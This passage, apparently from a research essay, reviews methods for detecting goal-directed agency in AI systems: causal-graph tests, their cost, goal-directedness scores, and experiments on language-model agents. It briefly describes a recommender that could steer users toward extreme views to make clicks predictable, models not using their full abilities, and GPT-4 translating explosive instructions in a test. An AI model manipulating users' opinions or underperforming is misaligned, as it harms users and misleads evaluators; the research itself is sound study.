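If each round instead lasts two days, the first day's move and payoff become variables in the graph, and the mouse observes both before its second move. On the second day, it always repeats a successful move and changes an unsuccessful one. No change to the ice or the cheese alters that rule, so the second move is no longer a decision, even though the mouse itself has not changed. Everitt's construction answers part of Carey's objection, but someone still has to specify what repeats.

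### Mechanisms that nobody can change

Roman Leventov made a more radical objection in a long comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues. He argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and people know about it only through the variable it governs. On this view, such mechanism variables stand for beliefs. Beliefs come from observation, so the arrows should run from the mouse's position to the slipperiness of the ice rather than the reverse. Leventov redrew the mouse's graph accordingly, with all three mechanisms stored in the mouse's brain.

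This seems wrong for the ice. An experimenter can spread grit on it, and it is slippery whether or not the mouse has formed a belief about it. The mouse's beliefs matter too, but the repeated-game construction already includes the mouse's learning in the arrow from the ice to the mouse's decision rule. To that extent, Leventov's graph and the original describe the same process in different amounts of detail.

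His objection is stronger when the mechanism is something like the way a person's opinions change, which no experimenter can set at will. Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure and intervene on every mechanism. Leventov agreed with this advice but thought it contradicted much of the paper.

He also questioned whether there is a clear boundary between the two layers. He drew his own graph of a standard actor-critic algorithm from a textbook, putting the critic's estimates inside the mechanism for the actor's decision. This gave one agent where Kenton and colleagues had found two. Both graphs may be accurate, as with the coarse and detailed graphs of the mouse. But even the textbook's line-by-line description of the algorithm doesn't determine which parts belong in which layer.

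Leventov also objected that reflective agents can change their policy after a single event. Suppose a shopkeeper gives credit until a customer disappears without paying, then refuses it to everyone that same afternoon. Other customers who foresee this may ask for credit early in the day. If an episode lasts a day, the graph needs an arrow from an ordinary variable (the unpaid bill) to a mechanism (the shopkeeper's rule), which Algorithm 1 does not allow.

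A modeller can get around this by giving the shopkeeper a larger rule, which is to offer credit until somebody fails to pay. The unpaid bill is then an observation, and the shopkeeper reacts to it as a thermostat reacts to the temperature. The shopkeeper can still pass the test by changing the larger rule, for example if a new law makes debts easy to recover. But the change of mind that afternoon no longer counts as evidence of agency, though most people would consider it a clear sign.

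Leventov concluded that the paper contains no valid method for discovering agents from empirical data. He also suggested calling the systems it describes "consequentialists", because readers bring their own ideas of what an agent is.

Everitt replied that the experiment can be useful even if nobody runs it. When a reader objected that the paper repeatedly refers to empirical data and real systems, he conceded that he had played down the experiments slightly too much, and said it is important that they can detect agents in principle. But he said that an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment is "not possible, at least not yet", and that the main benefit of an experiment one could run is to ground people's thinking.

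The dispute over Christiano's drawing supports him. Nobody had to train an actor and a critic, because it was enough to agree that the actor would adapt if someone reversed its score.

This defence brings the causal framework closer to open games, since both now appear as languages for stating assumptions precisely. But a modeller who marks a variable as a decision in a causal graph is still predicting that its rule would change under some intervention, which could be false. Calling a component of an open game a player implies no such prediction, because an open game can include stubborn players, who would keep the same strategy under any intervention.

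### What it would cost to run the test

The mouse's graph has six variables: its move, its position, its payoff and the three mechanisms. These form 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs, and Algorithm 1 tests each pair under every combination of values for the other four variables. If every variable has only two values, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations per pair and 480 comparisons in total. Many comparisons use the same measurements, so 192 distinct experiments are enough, each leaving one variable free and setting the other five in one of 32 ways.

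The algorithm stops testing a pair as soon as it finds a response, so it uses most of its comparisons to show that arrows are absent. The mouse's graph has seven arrows. Each of the 23 pairs without an arrow needs all 16 comparisons, for a total of 368.

Two values per mechanism are also too few to find terminal edges. The mechanism for the mouse's position needs four settings, so that the position can copy the mouse's move, reverse it, or stay fixed at either square regardless of the move. The payoff's mechanism also needs four. These extra settings raise the number of distinct experiments from 192 to 640. In 128 of these, the mouse's rule is the free variable, and each experiment lasts as many episodes as the mouse needs to learn.

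The number of comparisons grows rapidly with the size of the graph, because each new object-level variable also adds a mechanism variable. With *n* object-level variables and two possible values for every variable, including the mechanism variables, the number of comparisons is 2*n*(2*n* − 1) × 2²ⁿ⁻².

| Object-level variables | All variables | Ordered pairs | Combinations per pair | Comparisons |
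|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 16 | 480 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 256 | 23,040 |
| 10 | 20 | 380 | 262,144 | 99,614,720 |

Kenton's rough estimate of the running time covers only the column of ordered pairs, but the number of combinations quadruples with each object-level variable added.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. If the experimenter is sure that no object-level variable affects a mechanism, they can ignore the mouse's move, position and payoff when looking for arrows between its three mechanisms. That leaves six ordered pairs of mechanisms to test. For each pair, the third mechanism can be held at either of two values, so 12 comparisons are enough. But this works only if the experimenter has already sorted the variables correctly into object-level variables and mechanisms, and Carey said no method does that.

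Another option is to merge variables until the graph is small enough. Kenton expected that the merged graph would usually still show whether a system contains any agent, though not how many. Kenton had no results to support this.

The resources each experiment needs matter as much as the number of experiments. To test a training process, developers have to retrain the program for every setting of its environment. A few hundred training runs are feasible for a program that plays the mouse's game, but not for a large language model. Kenton and colleagues saw most promise for automatic discovery where experiments need few resources, as in software simulations.

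### One diagram with two meanings

The recommendation system from earlier shows what the causal test can add even if nobody runs it in full. The system sees *M*, a model of the user's initial opinion *H*₁, and then chooses content *D*. The user's opinion afterwards is *H*₂. The system's score *U* is the number of clicks that the model predicts. If the score used real clicks instead, the system might push users towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict.

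Everitt and others judged the design safe in this respect because no arrow in the game graph runs from the later opinion to the score. But the graph leaves out where the predictions come from.

Suppose the system can show calm or inflammatory content. Inflammatory content draws in suggestible populations, who click more, while resistant populations click less. The engineers might predict clicks with a formula written in advance that uses only the initial opinion, or they might fit the predictions to records of past clicks. The numbers below are invented to show the difference.

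| Source of the predictions | Suggestible users: predicted clicks | System shows | Resistant users: predicted clicks | System shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula written in advance | calm 5, inflammatory 4 | calm | calm 5, inflammatory 4 | calm |
| Fitted to past clicks | calm 5, inflammatory 8 | inflammatory | calm 5, inflammatory 3 | calm |

Both versions have the same game graph, but in the fitted version the system shows inflammatory content exactly when that content influences people. Its policy has adapted to the way content changes their opinions, and Kenton and colleagues interpret this as influencing the user in a goal-directed way.

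The mechanised causal graphs of the two versions differ by one arrow, from the mechanism of the user's later opinion to the mechanism of the score. To test for it, an experimenter changes how users react, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the same content gets a different score. The score changes in the version that uses fitted predictions but not in the version that uses a formula written in advance. Neither version has a direct arrow from the users' reaction to the system's policy, because holding the scoring rule fixed blocks the effect.

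Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and others probably had something like the formula in mind. But fitting predictions to past data is common, and a reader of the game graph could reasonably assume that was done here. If the same graph supports both conclusions, nobody can tell from it alone whether the design is safe.

Leventov thought the original diagram was muddled in another way. He considered the user model *M* a mechanism already, since it describes the user's initial opinion, and he drew several of the arrows differently. Yet he also found that the users' reactions need not affect the scoring rule if that rule is a fixed formula. So the disagreement about which variables are mechanisms did not prevent agreement on what to ask about this system.

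Nobody can set how millions of people react to inflammatory videos, so Leventov's general objection applies here. But the engineers don't need to, because they can read their own code to see whether it fits the predictions to past clicks. Kenton and colleagues allow for this, saying that one can identify agents and their incentives from a system's architecture as well as by experiment.

A string diagram can have the same ambiguity. If the modeller draws the predictions as a function from the user model and the content to a number of clicks, the box looks the same wherever the function came from. To show its origin, the modeller could give the box a parameter port and connect that port to the process that fits the predictions to past clicks. The theory allows this, but it has no test that would show a modeller that the port is needed.

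## What have tests and theorems shown about goal-directed AI systems?

Researchers can't tell what a trained neural network pursues by reading its weights, so they have looked for tests. Nobody seems to have published a run of Algorithm 1 on a trained AI system. Some existing experiments build on Kenton and colleagues' definition, while others only address the same subject, and most of them measure something other than adaptation.

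### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) called the algorithm in Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* theoretical and proposed a score that is computable, at least in small examples. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers. The 2024 paper returned to Dennett's intentional stance, so its score treats a variable as goal-directed towards a utility to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this utility" predicts the variable's behaviour better than chance.

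To compute the score, the evaluator picks a possible decision and a possible utility. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, the evaluator finds the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision, these policies choose each move with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is 0, the moves are random, and if β is large, they are nearly optimal. A negative β gives a policy that favours the worse moves. The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, uses the β that fits best:

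score = max over β of E[log π_β(*D*)] − log(1 / number of moves).

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is log 2, because it gives the move towards the cheese a probability of exp(β)/(exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log ½, or −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two possible moves.

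A prediction can be good without any adaptation. Suppose the cheese again moves from *q* = 0.9 to *q* = 0.1. The evaluator scores the frozen program from earlier and a program that keeps learning over equally long periods before and after the move.

| Program | Score before the move | Score after the move | Score for both periods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
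| Frozen policy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

After the move, the frozen program always goes the worse way, and the hypothesis that it is avoiding cheese predicts this perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues treat avoiding a utility as just as goal-directed as pursuing it, though they mention that one could make the scores for avoidance negative. The last column assumes that the model policy can take the cheese's usual location into account. No single β then predicts the frozen program better than a coin toss, because any value that improves the predictions in one period worsens them in the other. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying their measure to the results of interventions in this way, but leave it to future work.

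The score also cannot replace terminal edges. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if one variable blocks every path from a decision to a target, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards the blocking variable as towards the target. The mouse on the ice therefore scores at least as high for its position as for the cheese, whereas Algorithm 1 labels only the payoff as a utility. This helps detection because a system that is goal-directed towards next week's outcome will also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow's, so the evaluator does not have to wait a week.

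MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simulated policies in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. A policy that acted at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 with respect to the game's actual reward, and one that did so 90% of the time scored 0.008. The optimal policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when they lengthened the goal from one square to four, since more policies then do well by accident.

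When the researchers instead let a neural network search for the utility that best predicted the policy, the scores hardly changed, at 34.3 and 35.4. The search found a utility that rewarded only the nearest goal squares. This predicted the policy better than the reward the researchers had set, because the optimal policy always headed for those squares.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

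A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

The tasks involve stacking simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.9 cm for one measurement and 0.3 cm for the average of nine.

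Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by having it estimate one block's height in a separate task. They then simulated building 10,000 towers, each from the two blocks that would look tallest given measurement errors as large as the model's. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm, the model scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

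In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers, or do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. In the building tasks, the environment replaced the model's action with a random one 20% of the time. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

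Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the margin of error was too large to rule out that they reached it. Models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

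These models are now old, and the scores depend on the assumption that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. A low score may also mean that a model is pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly.

More importantly for the causal definition, the experimenters never varied how the actions worked. They could have raised the chance of a random action from 20% to 60%, told the model, and checked whether it changed its plan. Without such a comparison, the score measures how hard a model works towards a stated goal, but not whether its policy depends on the effects of its actions.

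### Changing what an action leads to

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) contains the experiments closest to Kenton and colleagues' definition. Under the paper's own definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would behave differently once that outcome was guaranteed. For instance, Alice waters her plants intending them to grow if she would stop once they were certain to grow anyway.

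Ward and colleagues apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program had trained on levels with the coin in many different places. It changed its route when the coin moved, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

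In one test, a user who might be having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves, but it recommended the aspirin when the user added that an ambulance was on its way. In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had mentioned a banana but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple, which shows that it was not simply reacting to the name of a fruit.

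One result shows how such tests can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused to when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence also made it clear that the text was about C-4, so GPT-4's training to avoid harm may have caused the refusal. A prompt that mentioned C-4 without saying that the user knew how to make it would help to distinguish these explanations. Each GPT-4 result comes from a single conversation, so the results illustrate the method but are weak evidence about the model.

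Ties are a problem here too. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese whichever way it goes. A mouse that always breaks ties in favour of right, as Kenton and colleagues' theorem requires, keeps going right, and Ward and colleagues' test then implies that it never intended to get the cheese. Ward and colleagues' theorem avoids this by assuming that an agent abandons its old behaviour as soon as that behaviour has no advantage, so the two theorems make opposite assumptions about what an indifferent agent does.

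Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a map in text form and asked it to walk to a goal square. On some maps a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key. It did so in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17 of 100 attempts.

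This comes close to a test of adaptation, though Arghal and colleagues did not design it as one. When picking up the key no longer led to the goal, the model mostly stopped picking it up. The key still influenced the model somewhat, since 75% of its mistakes on these maps were steps towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

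However, the map given to the model showed that the door was missing. As with any model whose weights are fixed, the verdict depends on whether the modeller counts that information as an observation or as part of the decision rule. A more direct test would change only the effects of the actions and keep the map the same, for example by swapping "left" and "right" and letting the model detect the swap.

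Psychologists have long used a related test called *outcome devaluation*. They train a person or an animal to act for a reward, make the reward worthless, and then watch whether the action continues without further feedback. The subject stops if the action was goal-directed and continues if it was a habit. Because the subject cannot learn during the test, the test examines the policy rather than the training that produced it, and the frozen program would fail. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe a version for language-model agents but have not run it.

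A related experiment comes from an earlier preprint. In each of sixteen pairs, two copies of a small language model started out the same, took the same actions and earned the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. This suggests that training can leave a lasting trace of whether actions had any effect, but the experiment did not test whether a policy changes when the effects of its actions change.

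Schulz and Scheuber also raise a difficulty for any test that uses prompts. A language model is trained on many descriptions of how people respond to changed circumstances, so its answer may change only because it is continuing a familiar pattern of text. For example, anyone familiar with medical advice could predict that GPT-4's answer would change once an ambulance was coming. Kenton and colleagues' definition does not depend on why a policy adapts, but a model that adapts by following familiar text may stop adapting in situations that nobody has written about.

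*Utility Engineering* (2025) examines stated preferences instead of actions. It uses 20 small scenarios in which two starting states lead to a good or bad outcome with known probabilities. If one state has a 70% chance of the good outcome and the other 20%, and the outcomes are worth 1 and 0, a consistent model should value the states at 0.7 and 0.2. More capable models fitted this pattern better, which suggests that they value some states for what those states lead to, but the test doesn't show whether they would act accordingly.

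### What must an adaptive system contain?

Theorems offer another route to detection, because a system that adapts well to many changes must contain information about the world. Richens and Everitt proved a result of this kind in 2024. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) summarises it as showing that an agent that can adapt to shifts in its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. The theorem covers a single agent whose decision affects its utility directly, not through other variables. That excludes many practical systems, as well as the mouse, whose move affects its utility only through where it ends up. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to such cases in 2025.

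For example, suppose an experimenter puts the mouse's cheese on the right in every episode (*q* = 1) and adds a lever that delivers cheese with probability *r*. Going right succeeds with probability *p* = 0.75, so an optimal mouse goes right while *r* is below 0.75 and pulls the lever once *r* is higher. An observer who has never measured the ice can find *p* from the value of *r* at which the mouse switches. A mouse that chooses correctly for every *r* must therefore contain the value of *p* in some form. Without the lever, the observer could learn only whether *p* is above or below one half, so a system that adapts to few changes needs to contain very little information about its environment.

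In 2025, Richens and others proved a related theorem about agents that can pursue many goals on request. If such an agent reliably achieves goals that take several steps, one can use its policy to reconstruct how actions change the environment. The reconstruction is more accurate when the agent is more reliable or can handle longer goals. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and does not extend to agents that can manage only single-step goals.

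These theorems imply that a system with no model of its environment cannot adapt well to a wide range of changes. But finding such a model is not enough to identify an agent, because it does not show that the system uses the model to choose actions. The theorems also do not remove the work of full causal discovery, since the observer still has to see how the system chooses under many conditions.

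Experiments show that language models can have information without using it. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to read GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity and reconstruct the map the model was navigating. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were correct on the reconstructed one, so many of the model's errors seem to come from an inaccurate representation of the map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, editing this activity changed the model's choice of action only when the researchers edited every layer at once.

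*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 3,194 decisions by the same model. The researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate where it "believed" it was, and its past choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The *belief-action gap* is the value lost by not taking the best action according to those estimates. It averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate answer and 0.268 after the model had reasoned in text. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

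The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted the model's choice among four actions only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. More convincingly, when Okcu and colleagues replaced part of the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, the model's action followed the replacement, whereas editing its internal activity had little effect. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) similarly reports that language-model agents can represent the future value of an action without reliably using it to decide.

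### Is there anything objective to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no test of this kind can be objective. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They mainly criticise MacDermott and colleagues' measure, using the mouse example to argue against it.

Some of their counterexamples seem weak. They argue that when there is no cheese, a wandering mouse is as goal-directed towards cheese as it could be, because every policy does equally well. But the measure gives every policy a score of 0 in that case, which sensibly records that the behaviour provides no evidence about the goal. They also imagine a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. Watching this mouse reveals nothing about whether it wants to fall in, but an experimenter could open a way out and see whether the mouse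 takes it.

Their argument about the granularity of goals is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, the whole cheese or only its protein, to eat it now or to keep it for later. An evaluator can test each distinction by experiment, for example by separating the protein from the rest and seeing which part the mouse goes for. But there are endless distinctions, and evaluators can test only those they think of. Each result is still a fact about the mouse, but the evaluator can claim only to have found a goal described in the chosen variables, not *the* goal.

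Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that one can find goals by looking inside a system, because many different mechanisms could serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This evidence is limited because the networks were tiny and the classifiers saw only raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues worked with activity during a task. But Arghal and colleagues mainly recovered the map and the next few moves, and locating the goal square in a model's activity does not show that reaching it is the model's goal.

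MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded part of the case, saying that their score depends heavily on the choice of variables and measures the evidence those variables provide. If the variables include a system's own outputs, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Arghal and colleagues cite Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism as a reason to combine behavioural tests with internal ones. They also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and others that what one can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour is strictly limited when the agent's picture of the world differs from reality.

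Rajcic and Søgaard want to keep some form of measurement. They propose watching AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and studying how persistent behaviour arises, without first deciding what goal to look for. However, someone still has to decide what to vary in the simulation and which behaviour to record.

### Open games as software

Researchers in compositional game theory have concentrated on producing tools for building models. The Institute for Categorical Cybernetics, a research group that develops theory and software for governing systems that learn and make decisions, works with the Open Game Engine, a program whose users write games in a language that resembles Python. A series of posts on the institute's website describes work on a new programming language in which every program is an optic, the two-way process behind open games with agency.

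Most of the applications the institute describes are economic. One post explains how reusable components could make it faster to build models tailored to a particular decision, and another explores what happens in large random games when players keep switching to their best responses. Others cover beliefs in economic interaction and how knowledge travels through an economy. The institute has also described Q-learning in the same mathematical terms, which is the closest its work comes to trained AI systems.

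None of the posts listed on the institute's home page describes a search for goals in a trained model. The software would need the players and their preferences as input, and an evaluator studying a trained model is still trying to find these out.
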